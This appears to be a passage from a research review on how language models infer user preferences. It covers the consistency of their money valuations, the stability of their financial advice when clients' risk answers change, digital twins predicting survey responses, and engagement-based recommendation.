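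Qwen's lower count doesn't show that it was more consistent. Its remaining errors were at least as large as other models', but its answers seem to have varied more from one reply to the next, which makes a contradiction harder to distinguish from chance. For one apartment description, Qwen's 2.9 percent error could easily have been random, while Claude's 1.2 percent error could not.

The percentages for the three domains are also not directly comparable. For each hotel description, three values had to account for 23 average answers, while for flights, 19 values had to account for 38, so the flight model could fit more of the contradictions. Comparing the two questions directly avoids this problem and also shows large disagreements for hotels. For four of the six models, the disagreement was clearly at least a quarter of the average price in more than half of the hotel pairs. No model reached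 that level in more than about one in nine flight or apartment pairs.

The hotel offers were unusual because they combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000. The formula may be too simple for such prices, because it assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price. A traveller who has just spent $1,000 on a bad room may need the next dollar more. Some of the discrepancy could therefore come from the formula rather than the model's answers.

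Ford and colleagues also asked each model for the difference in value between two offers, then checked whether it matched the sum of the differences along a series of offers in between. With two steps, the direct answer and the sum detectably disagreed in 6 to 69 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. In a separate test, the average gap for GPT-OSS grew from 8 percent of the price with two steps to 36 percent with sixteen. For GPT-5.5, it grew from 6 to 12 percent. That test used only four series, so it doesn't establish how fast such errors grow in general.

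### Coherent rankings without coherent money values

A model can rank options consistently and still give contradictory amounts for how much more one is worth than another. Suppose its answers imply that, after allowing for price, flight B is worth $10 more to the user than flight A, C is worth $10 more than B, and C is worth $100 more than A. All three answers rank C best and A worst, but the amounts conflict because the two smaller differences add up to only $20.

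Across the six models, the answers to the two questions disagreed detectably in 61 of 72 hotel comparisons, but they clearly favoured opposite hotels in only one. Errors for flights were smaller relative to price, yet the answers favoured opposite flights in 12 of 108 comparisons. This is probably because the hotel offers differed so much that even a large error seldom changed their order, whereas a small error can reverse the order of two similar flights.

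Whether the contradictions matter therefore depends on what the adviser has to do. It needs only a ranking to choose the best hotel from a list, but it needs a dollar value to decide whether to accept a $150 upgrade or how much to bid for a room. The CCEI wouldn't reveal this problem, because it measures the consistency of choices made from budgets, not of stated amounts.

### What the contradictions mean for a particular user

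Some of the inconsistency may come from people's own preferences. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) studied people who choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. They traced this mainly to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize, because they give payoffs more weight when setting a price than when choosing. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked in what sense preferences exist if people rank options differently depending on how the question is put. A model that perfectly predicted the answers of someone with these reversals would fail Ford and colleagues' test.

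Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models were more or less consistent than the users they stood in for. It is also unclear which of two conflicting answers would serve the user better. The researchers recommend checking a model's judgments against those of real people where possible.

Their result also leaves open whether a choice record would help, because the models saw only a verbal description. "I would pay somewhat more for a shorter flight" could mean many amounts, and a record showing that the user once paid $60 to save two hours would narrow them down. In one of Reusens and colleagues' tests, a record seemed to correct an overly literal reading of a description. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Llama's choices implied that club access was worth minus HK$190. Adding three earlier choices of the cheaper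 room raised this to a more believable HK$181. But GPT-4o still gave two features negative values when the same choices were added.

A record of past choices could also make the answers less consistent, as real people's records did for GPT-4's portfolio advice. Asking a model both of Ford and colleagues' questions, with and without the same person's record, would show which effect is larger.

Even if the answers agreed completely, that would not show that they fit the person, because a model that valued flights by the same formula for every user would also pass the test.

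## Financial advice when the same person answers differently

Ford and colleagues gave the models a fixed description of each user, but real people describe themselves differently from one day to the next. An investment adviser usually asks how much risk a client is willing to take. If the client's answer changes, an adviser that follows it closely will recommend a different portfolio, even if nothing else about the client has changed. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used real people's repeated answers to measure how much such changes affect current models' advice.

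### How often people change their answer

The US Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Respondents chose one of four statements about investment risk, ranging from taking substantial risks for substantial returns to taking no financial risks. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41 percent of respondents changed their answer, and 7.5 percent moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that respondents stayed in exactly the same order of risk tolerance, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second.

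The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people probably changed their minds. But the average answer barely changed, so the crisis didn't simply push everyone in one direction. A smaller study in Basel and Berlin, with no crisis between its two rounds, asked 171 people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then asked them again six months later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.57, and 36 percent of the ratings changed by at least two points.

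### The same household, advised twice

Bakshi and colleagues took 800 households from the US panel, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. Each prompt gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, followed by the risk question and one answer, and asked the model what percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks. The researchers wrote two prompts for each household, identical except that one used the 2007 answer and the other used the 2009 answer. To measure the models' randomness, they also repeated identical prompts for the first 200 households.

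The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points. The last column shows how far the advice moved for each level of change in the answer.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice | Per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
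| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

The models therefore had high repeat consistency, but their advice to the same person was not stable. For a household with $100,000 to invest, a change of 30 points moves $30,000 into or out of stocks. Three rewordings of the prompt changed the average swing by at most 2.5 points, and reducing the randomness of the models' word choice made no detectable difference. The Basel and Berlin ratings moved the advice by 11 to 18 points, so the result doesn't depend on the crisis.

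*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave three models the same 1,000 fictional investors five times each, and between 83 and 92 percent of the investors got the same recommendation every time. That is reassuring about the models' randomness, but a developer who tests an adviser only by repeating fixed profiles would miss how its recommendations change when the same client chooses a slightly different answer.

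Advice was least stable for younger clients. The average swing across the seven models was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' recommendations also shifted more when they did. This is because the models limit how much older clients should hold in stocks, whatever those clients answer. Less wealthy households had larger swings too, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, income and education.

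### Why one answer moves the advice so far

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients whose characteristics varied almost independently of one another. They then fitted statistical models that predicted each portfolio from the client's profile. For most of the language models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon mattered much less, and income hardly at all. For the full GPT-5.4 model, the weight was more evenly spread.

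Ross and Lo argue that a suitable portfolio should depend on several facts, so a rule that follows a single answer must be wrong. For example, a client about to retire may be willing to take a large risk but unable to afford the loss. They make this argument without claiming to know the right portfolio for each client. Making the models search the web before answering didn't solve the problem, and it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next.

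Bakshi and colleagues found the same dependence when they described 100 households 11 times each, once with each rating from 0 to 10. The average recommended stock share was 48 to 72 points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any household, however young or rich.

### How much weight an answer deserves

Financial advice should change somewhat when a client's answers change, since an adviser should respond to what the client wants. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of unreliable measurements, gives a way to calculate how much. It treats each answer as the person's true attitude plus noise. The answer's reliability is the share of the variation between people's answers that comes from real differences in attitude. If attitudes stay the same between two interviews and the noise is independent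 each time, the retest correlation equals the reliability.

Suppose the total variation in the answers is 100 units. With a reliability of 0.47, real differences in attitude account for 47 units and noise for 53. The other facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, predict 21 units, and an adviser who has those facts already knows that part. The remaining 79 units consist of 26 units of attitude and 53 of noise, so the weight on the part of the answer that the facts don't predict should be

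(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

The best estimate of the client's attitude is then

estimate = prediction from the facts + 0.33 × (answer − prediction from the facts).

We can number the statements from 1, the most cautious, to 4, the boldest. If a client's facts predict a 2 and the client answers 3, the estimate of the client's true attitude is 2.33. If the same client answers 2 next time, the estimate falls by only a third of a level. An adviser that changes the recommended share of stocks by 27 percentage points for each level of true attitude should therefore lower it by only 9.

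Applying this formula to a model requires knowing how the model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer. Bakshi and colleagues approximated this by adding a line to the prompt that described answers to the question as very reliable. Five of the models responded to the answer almost equally strongly with and without the line. Without it, Claude Haiku 5.5's response was 89 percent as strong as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77 percent as strong. Under the formula, it should have been 33 percent. By this measure, the models' advice swung 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

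This conclusion assumes that the noise is unrelated to the client's attitude and the other facts, and that the model's advice changes in proportion to the answer and those facts. It also assumes that the response with the added line reflects how the model would adjust the portfolio to the client's attitude. If the model ignored the line and kept discounting the answer, the excess would look too large.

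The most doubtful assumption is that the retest correlation measures reliability, because real changes of mind lower the correlation just as noise does. Someone who has lost a job between interviews may have good reason to want less risk, and the advice should change too. Evidence from other surveys suggests that 0.47 is too low for this reason. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people, using a model that separates random error from real change over time. They estimated the average reliability of self-reported willingness to take risks at 0.61, with estimates of 0.52 to 0.66 for different areas of life.

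At a reliability of 0.6, the weight on the answer rises to about 0.49, and the models' swings are 1.6 to 2.2 times too large. At 0.8, which is higher than any retest reliability Bakshi and colleagues know of for a single question, six models still overreact by 30 to 50 percent, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's excess is no longer distinguishable from zero. So the models probably rely too heavily on the answer, but how much is uncertain. The benchmark also tests only whether a model allows for noise when it applies its own view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, and that view could be mistaken.

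### Warning the model or asking the client

One easy remedy is to tell the model how often people's answers change. The researchers added a note that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement when asked again a couple of years later. This reduced the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six models, but by only 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol.

A smaller swing can mean that the advice is less personalised, so the researchers also divided the swing by how much the advice differed between people. This ratio fell clearly in four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, where it went from 0.46 to 0.28. These models relied less on the risk answer and more on other facts, mostly the client's age.

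Worryingly, the note raised the average recommended stock share from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk. For clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance, the share fell by only 6 to 8 points. The models seem to have responded to the warning by moving everyone towards a generic middle portfolio, which is a large change for a client who starts near zero. Correct discounting would instead move each client's recommendation towards what their own facts predict. The increases and reductions would then largely cancel out, and the average recommendation would change by only about 2 points.

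Even correct discounting would give some stocks to people who asked for none. If a client answers 1 and their facts predict 1.6, the estimated attitude is 1.4. At 27 points per level, that adds about 11 points of stocks. This may be the best statistical guess, but it is up to the client to say how much risk they are willing to take, whereas age and wealth bear on how much they can afford. The adviser can't tell from a single answer whether the adjustment overrides what the client meant or corrects a wrongly ticked box, so the adviser needs more information from the client.

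Asking more questions doesn't automatically make the advice more consistent while keeping it personal. The researchers gave the models the Basel and Berlin participants' answers to three questions about how likely they would be to make particular investments, such as putting 10 percent of their income into a growth fund. The advice then changed somewhat less when the same person answered differently, but in most models the differences in advice between people shrank about as much. The average recommended stock share also fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. The three questions were about specific products, so a better questionnaire that measures the same attitude several times might still help.

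Asking the client about the discrepancy worked much better. For 200 of the US households, the researchers showed the models the 2007 answer as the client's previous answer, followed by a new answer one level away. In one version, the client then explained that they had misunderstood the statements and that the old answer still held. In the other, the client confirmed that they had deliberately changed their mind. A good adviser should keep the same advice in the first case and change it in the second. The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved, averaged over the seven models.

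| How the model advised | After a mistaken answer | After a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| At once, with the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After one clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| With the question and reply in a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

Without the question, the mistaken and deliberate answers produce identical prompts, so no adviser could tell them apart. The warning roughly halved the response to both kinds of answer. The single-prompt version worked about as well as the conversation, so the improvement came from the extra information rather than the format.

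The test was a best case because the researchers wrote the clarifying question and scripted clear replies to it. Real clients may not know why their answer changed. The researchers also didn't test whether a model would notice the discrepancy and ask about it without help.

### What a longer record could add

A service that keeps a client's past answers could average them so that some of the noise cancels out. If each answer has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k answers has reliability

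k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For five answers with a reliability of 0.47, this gives 2.35 / 2.88, or about 0.82. This figure is calculated rather than found by experiment. In the earlier example, averaging five answers cuts the noise from 53 units to 10.6, so the weight on the average should be 26 / (26 + 10.6), or about 0.71. If one of the five answers changed by a level, the average would move by 0.2, the estimated attitude by 0.14 and the advice by about 4 points, compared with the 27 points by which a typical model's advice moves now.

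The errors may not be independent, however. A client may misread the question the same way every time, and someone who answers five times in one week may repeat an answer from memory. Spreading the answers over several years avoids the memory problem but mixes old attitudes with new ones. It also delays the response to a real change of mind, since a lasting shift of one level would at first move the average by only a fifth of a level. A clarifying question could also help by showing when to stop relying on the old answers.

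A model may also fail to average a client's answers even when it has the record. In the clarification test, the prompts already included the client's previous answer, yet when only the latest answer changed, the advice from models that responded immediately moved by 33.5 points. Giving the two answers equal weight would have moved the advice about half as far as following the latest answer. Bakshi and colleagues recommend averaging a returning client's answers. They also suggest applying any discount for noise outside the prompt, where the operator can check it and explain it to the client.

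A record of choices is not necessarily more reliable than a stated answer. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of only 0.25 for tasks that infer risk preference from choices, and 0.33 for the investment tasks among them, even though most of these tasks combine several choices into a score. Choices also contain mistakes, and GPT-4 seems to have copied the Dutch participants' mistakes into its advice for them. A record of purchases may therefore need to be fairly long to measure a client's attitude to risk as well as one direct question does.

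### Comparisons with human advisers

Human advisers seem to rely less on any one answer than language models do. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and colleagues, in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as human advisers' advice. Human advice may therefore change less when a client answers differently, though perhaps partly because it is less personal. Earlier research by Foerster and colleagues found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to quite different clients. No one has yet given human advisers the same retest, so it is unclear whose advice would be more stable relative to how much it differs between clients.

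Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared language models with 190 professional advisers to wealthy clients in Western Europe. The models and the professionals were given the same ten descriptions of fictional clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, numbered from safest to riskiest. The professionals' average choice was 3.68. ChatGPT and Gemini chose portfolios that were 0.19 to 1.15 steps safer, depending on the model and the prompt. The professionals were also biased, since those who held more shares were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios.

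The published study extended the comparison to nine models, and most were again more cautious than the professionals and less responsive to differences between clients. According to *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026), some newer models recommended more risk than the professionals, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched their overall distribution. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the result from Rumpf and colleagues, because a model can follow a direct statement about risk very closely and still neglect the rest of the client's circumstances, as Ross and Lo found.

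The study estimated that £100,000 invested for 20 years would grow to about £230,700 under the average professional recommendation and to £189,100 under the most cautious model's. A typical adviser's fee of 1 percent a year would reduce the first figure to £190,300, removing nearly all of the difference. But these figures don't show which advice fitted the clients better, because a cautious client may reasonably accept a lower return.

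In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2's advice with what people do. They had about 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice, then simulated a lifetime of following the model's recommendations. The advice would move most people closer to standard economic guidance, with larger savings buffers, more diversified funds and fewer stocks after age 45. This would benefit people who would otherwise save little or hold no shares.

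The advice also depended on how people wrote. Men were advised to put a larger share of their portfolios in stocks than women were, and about two thirds of the gap came from differences in what they had written. The rest appeared when the researchers added only a label, "I am a man" or the equivalent for women, to otherwise identical requests. A client's phrasing can therefore affect the portfolio much as a changed answer to the risk question does, and repeating the same prompt would not reveal either effect.

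The advice also depends on the model. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 94 percent of the fictional investors, but all three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, agreed on only 73 percent. When the client was saving for education instead of retirement, GPT and Gemini recommended safer portfolios and Claude recommended riskier ones. *One Advisor for the Whole World* put the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice was nearly the same across countries and varied mainly with the model, although the explanations referred to local conditions.

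Clients are unlikely to detect these problems from the advice itself. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 US adults advice with the same facts, reasoning and recommendation, written in different styles. People rated the professional-planner style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice, so their ratings depended partly on presentation. Someone who sees only one recommendation also can't tell that a neighbouring answer would have moved it by 30 points.

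## Predicting real people's choices from their earlier answers

The financial studies measured how far advice moves when a client's answer changes, but they couldn't measure how well the advice fitted the client, because nobody knew which portfolio each person ought to hold. Researchers can measure fit with simulated customers, whose tastes they choose, but those customers aren't real people. Another approach is to survey real people, hide some of their answers, and have a model predict the hidden answers from the rest. Researchers call a model that stands in for one person this way a digital twin.

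### Building a twin from a survey

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions. The researchers left the answers to 88 of these out of the model's prompt and included the other 412. The 88 questions covered 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgement and a study in which people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price. Most of the answers in the prompt were self-descriptions rather than choices, with 279 on personality and only 34 on economic preferences such as attitudes to risk.

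A twin scores 1 on a question if it matches the person exactly and 0 if it is as far off as the scale allows. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833, because the miss is one sixth of the range. Twins running on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 59.2 percent for random answers. When the participants answered the 88 questions again in the fourth wave, their new answers scored 81.7 percent against their old ones.

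This retest score is the usual ceiling for a twin, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that the person might not give twice. The twins reached about 88 percent of it, while random answers reach 72 percent. The twins therefore covered only 56 percent of the distance between chance and the retest score.

The ceiling is also a little too low, because a very good twin could predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Suppose someone gives their preferred answer to a yes-or-no question 85 percent of the time. A twin that always gives the preferred answer will match them 85 percent of the time, but two of their own answers will agree only 74.5 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), because either one can differ from their preference.

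### A full record against demographics alone

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins built from people's earlier answers with twins given only a few demographic facts, a comparison missing from Toubia and colleagues' first test. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the same panel. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The correlation in the table measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers.

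| Information in GPT-4.1's prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly nine tenths of the twins' accuracy above chance was possible without any information about the person. Adding facts such as age, income and political party improved accuracy a little, and adding the full record brought no significant further improvement.

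The record did improve the correlation. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model might predict 3 for both from demographics alone, but 3 and 5 from their full records. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second set puts the two people in the right order and the right distance apart.

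That kind of error is easier to fix. If a model's answers were usually one point too high, an operator could subtract one, turning 3 and 5 into the correct 2 and 4. The record therefore holds some personal information that the accuracy figures don't reflect, but not much, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

The twins also stayed too close to the model's defaults. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answers of a twin with a full record were 0.175 of the scale away from those of the same model with no information, and 0.252 away from those of the person it represented. Similarly, GPT-4's portfolio advice varied much less between customers than their own tastes did.

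Changing the model didn't help. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the panel's data. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its word choice turned down.

### Better results from a German survey

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found much larger gains. They took 500 people from a long-running German household survey and hid their answers to 183 questions. Three open models predicted the hidden answers, first from 38 demographic answers alone and then with up to 728 further answers added. The table shows the results when the models reasoned before answering and were given the record as a series of questions and answers.

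| Model | Accuracy, demographics | Accuracy, full record | Correlation, demographics | Correlation, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 71.7% | 76.7% | 0.299 | 0.590 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 74.8% | 78.8% | 0.362 | 0.502 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 68.4% | 75.6% | 0.265 | 0.491 |

Stronger models are unlikely to be the reason, because all three are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on the American studies. The choice of questions probably matters more. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the hidden questions at random from the same survey, so even after they removed near-duplicates, a person's record often included answers on closely related subjects. But Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects.

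The German questions were also mostly about circumstances. The largest groups concerned migration, housing and work, and only about 7 of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's other answers about their job are a good guide to a missing one. The study is good evidence that a record helps a model fill gaps in topics the record already covers, but weak evidence that it helps the model predict a new choice that depends on taste.

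### The tastes people share

A model can predict many of a person's choices from what most people like. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 short life stories and varied details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, told only to answer as an adult American.

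The table shows roughly how often different predictions match one person's choice. Asterisks mark the two rows calculated from the study's estimates.

| Prediction | Matches the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The majority's underlying preference* | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |
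| The person's own underlying preference* | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better than another person did, partly because its answers were less noisy. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people choose at random about 30 percent of the time and otherwise follow their preference. They also estimate that, in an average pair of options, 80 percent of people share the majority's preference. An adviser that always picked the majority's preferred option would therefore match 71 percent of choices, and one that always picked each person's own preferred option would match 85 percent.

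So a choice record could add at most about 14 points here. The 68 percent accuracy involved no personalisation.

By the same estimates, about 29 percent of choices went to the less popular life. Roughly four in ten of those choices were slips by people who shared the majority's preference, though they could be mistaken for signs of unusual taste.

Telling GPT-5.4 about the person barely helped it predict their choices. The researchers added each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things such as risk, money and long life. With all of this information, the correlation between GPT-5.4's choices and the person's rose from 0.326 to 0.356 when it answered directly, but fell from 0.356 to 0.331 when it reasoned first. The information changed GPT-5.4's choices considerably, but didn't reliably move them closer to the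 person's own.

However, a person's attitudes and demographics are different from a record of their choices. Each participant chose one life from each of at least six pairs, so researchers could show a model five of those choices and have it predict the sixth. Comparing that prediction with the one GPT-5.4 makes without information about the participant would measure how much the earlier choices add to knowing what people generally prefer.

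Some ways of scoring twins hide this problem. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which built twins from two-hour interviews, calculated correlations across questions for each person rather than across people for each question. If nearly everyone values honesty more than fame, a twin that rates honesty higher will do well on the study's measure even if it has no information about the individual.

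### Which earlier answers help

A long record may contain only a few answers that bear on a new question. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, tried using personality to find them. They generated 1,200 preferences, each reflecting a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion or openness to new experience. For example, enjoying concerts only from the standing area near the stage counts as a sign of high extraversion. Each preference came with a question about a related decision and four possible answers.

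The models had to answer these questions using only preferences about other subjects. In one version, the five preferences in the prompt reflected the same trait as the question. In another, they reflected a mixture of traits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Preferences in the prompt | Gemma 3 (4B) | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.75 | 50.5 | 38 |
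| Five, mixed traits | 29.25 | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| Five, same trait as the question | 63 | 97.5 | 99.25 |

Gemma's accuracy rose to 76 percent when the prompt also labelled each matching preference with its correct trait. The gap between 76 and 29.25 percent exaggerates what an adviser could gain in practice, because the researchers selected the matching preferences using the trait that the correct answer expressed. Five extraverted preferences are a strong hint to pick the extraverted option. An adviser with a real user's history wouldn't know in advance which trait mattered.

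In a more realistic test, a search program picked the preferences without any labels. Gemma scored 30.25 percent with an ordinary program that looks for similar subject matter, and 43 percent with one trained to look for similar personality. The improvement is useful, but the preferences were still synthetic, and real people's choices may follow their personality less closely.

Adding more history didn't help Gemini, whose accuracy was 59.5 percent with 25 mixed preferences, slightly lower than with five. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that longer records helped, but most of the gain came before the last quarter of the questions. Adding answers in random order worked just as well as starting with those that best distinguish people from one another, which they had expected to be the most useful. An answer that sets someone apart in general may have nothing to do with the decision being predicted.

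### Preferences in long conversations

An assistant that talks with someone for months collects a record without a survey, but it has to keep using what it learned. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, PrefEval, in which many models followed a user's preference less than 10 percent of the time after ten turns of conversation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that even capable models get worse at following preferences as the conversation grows and the user expresses them less directly. Applying a preference to a new kind of situation is also difficult.

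A user's preferences may also change over time. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. One user likes philosophical discussions guided by questions, but starts to prefer direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

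The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 percent of the time, and ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, so the reply that looks best without it is usually wrong.

On average, 29 percent of the models' errors matched the old preference, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. The models were also 2.7 points less accurate when a preference had changed than when it hadn't. Both differences suggest that models keep relying on outdated preferences, but they are small. Accuracy was also poor for unchanged preferences, so missed changes explain only some of the errors.

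A smaller test with newer models helps separate remembering from inferring. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent with the full history and 27.0 percent with only the relevant conversations, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 and 58.0 percent. Neither model did better with the shorter history, so length wasn't what limited their scores. But adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

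But an assistant shouldn't assume that every major event changes what a person wants. The researchers also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and had them rate six relevant preferences before and after events they had planned. Large changes in several of these preferences followed only 17.5 percent of the events, so the old preference is usually still a reasonable guess. The assistant would settle the matter by asking the user, much as one clarifying question did for the investment clients who changed their answers.

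### Accurate predictions and good advice

None of these studies gave people advice and checked whether it left them better off. They score a model on how well it predicts what people do, including their mistakes. In one of Toubia and colleagues' held-back experiments, the best strategy was to bet on the more likely outcome every time. Only about 30 percent of people did this, but all of their twins did. This made the twins less accurate, although most people would have had a better chance of winning if they had bet as their twins did.

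Other differences between people and their twins are harder to judge. About 45 percent of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu that killed 10 percent of those affected. Only 4 percent of the twins refused it. The researchers treat refusal as a bias towards inaction, but some people may sincerely object to a risk that comes from their own decision. A twin that accepts the vaccine might be correcting a person's mistake or overriding their values, and its accuracy score would be the same either way.

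To find out whether a record benefits people, researchers would need an experiment with actual recommendations. They could randomly assign some participants to advice based on their own records and others to advice based on what most people prefer, then compare the results and how satisfied the participants were later. The most useful decisions to test would be those on which people's tastes differ, because advice based on common taste already serves most people well on the rest.

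## When past behaviour differs from what people say they want

A recommender can fit a person's record perfectly and still serve them badly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, though the guest hoped the host would take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad instead, a refill would probably be welcome. The host can't distinguish these cases by how much the guest ate.

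Impulse is only one reason past choices can mislead. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to separate people's intentions from their habits, biases and circumstances. For example, a traveller who always takes the 6 a.m. flight may like early starts, or may live near an airport with no later departures. Some choices are mistakes, as when a Dutch participant had bought overpriced portfolios and GPT-4 recommended similar ones.

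### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who views posts or videos one at a time. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts to each item, and a reflective self, which weighs the session against other ways to spend the time. The impulsive self reacts first, so the reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self doesn't want to continue.

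While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Viewing an item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self demands another item with probability p. This gives

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

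average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted on reflection, and the second covers those the user viewed only on impulse. The table shows four kinds of content, all with v = 1.6 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
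| Harder to stop viewing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 2 |
| Very hard to stop viewing | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would record the same improvement, from 5 items to 6, whether the user's benefit rose to 3.6 or fell to 2. If it kept making the content harder to stop viewing, sessions would grow to 8 items, where the user gets no benefit. Beyond that, the user would be better off staying away, so use would rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

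Impulsive appeal isn't always harmful, though. If the content that raised p to 0.5 also raised v from 1.6 to 2, the benefit would rise from 3 to 4. A platform therefore can't solve the problem by avoiding all content that people find hard to stop using.

In this model, the platform aims to benefit its users but harms them by treating use as a measure of benefit. The model also assumes that only the reflective self's preferences count, which a defender of revealed preference would dispute.

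### The audit of Twitter's ranking

The main field evidence comes from Twitter, now called X. Its ranking system predicted whether a user would engage with a post, for example by replying, reposting or lingering on it, and used those predictions to choose what to show. The system was not a language model, but like a language model shown someone's past choices, it inferred what people wanted from what they did.

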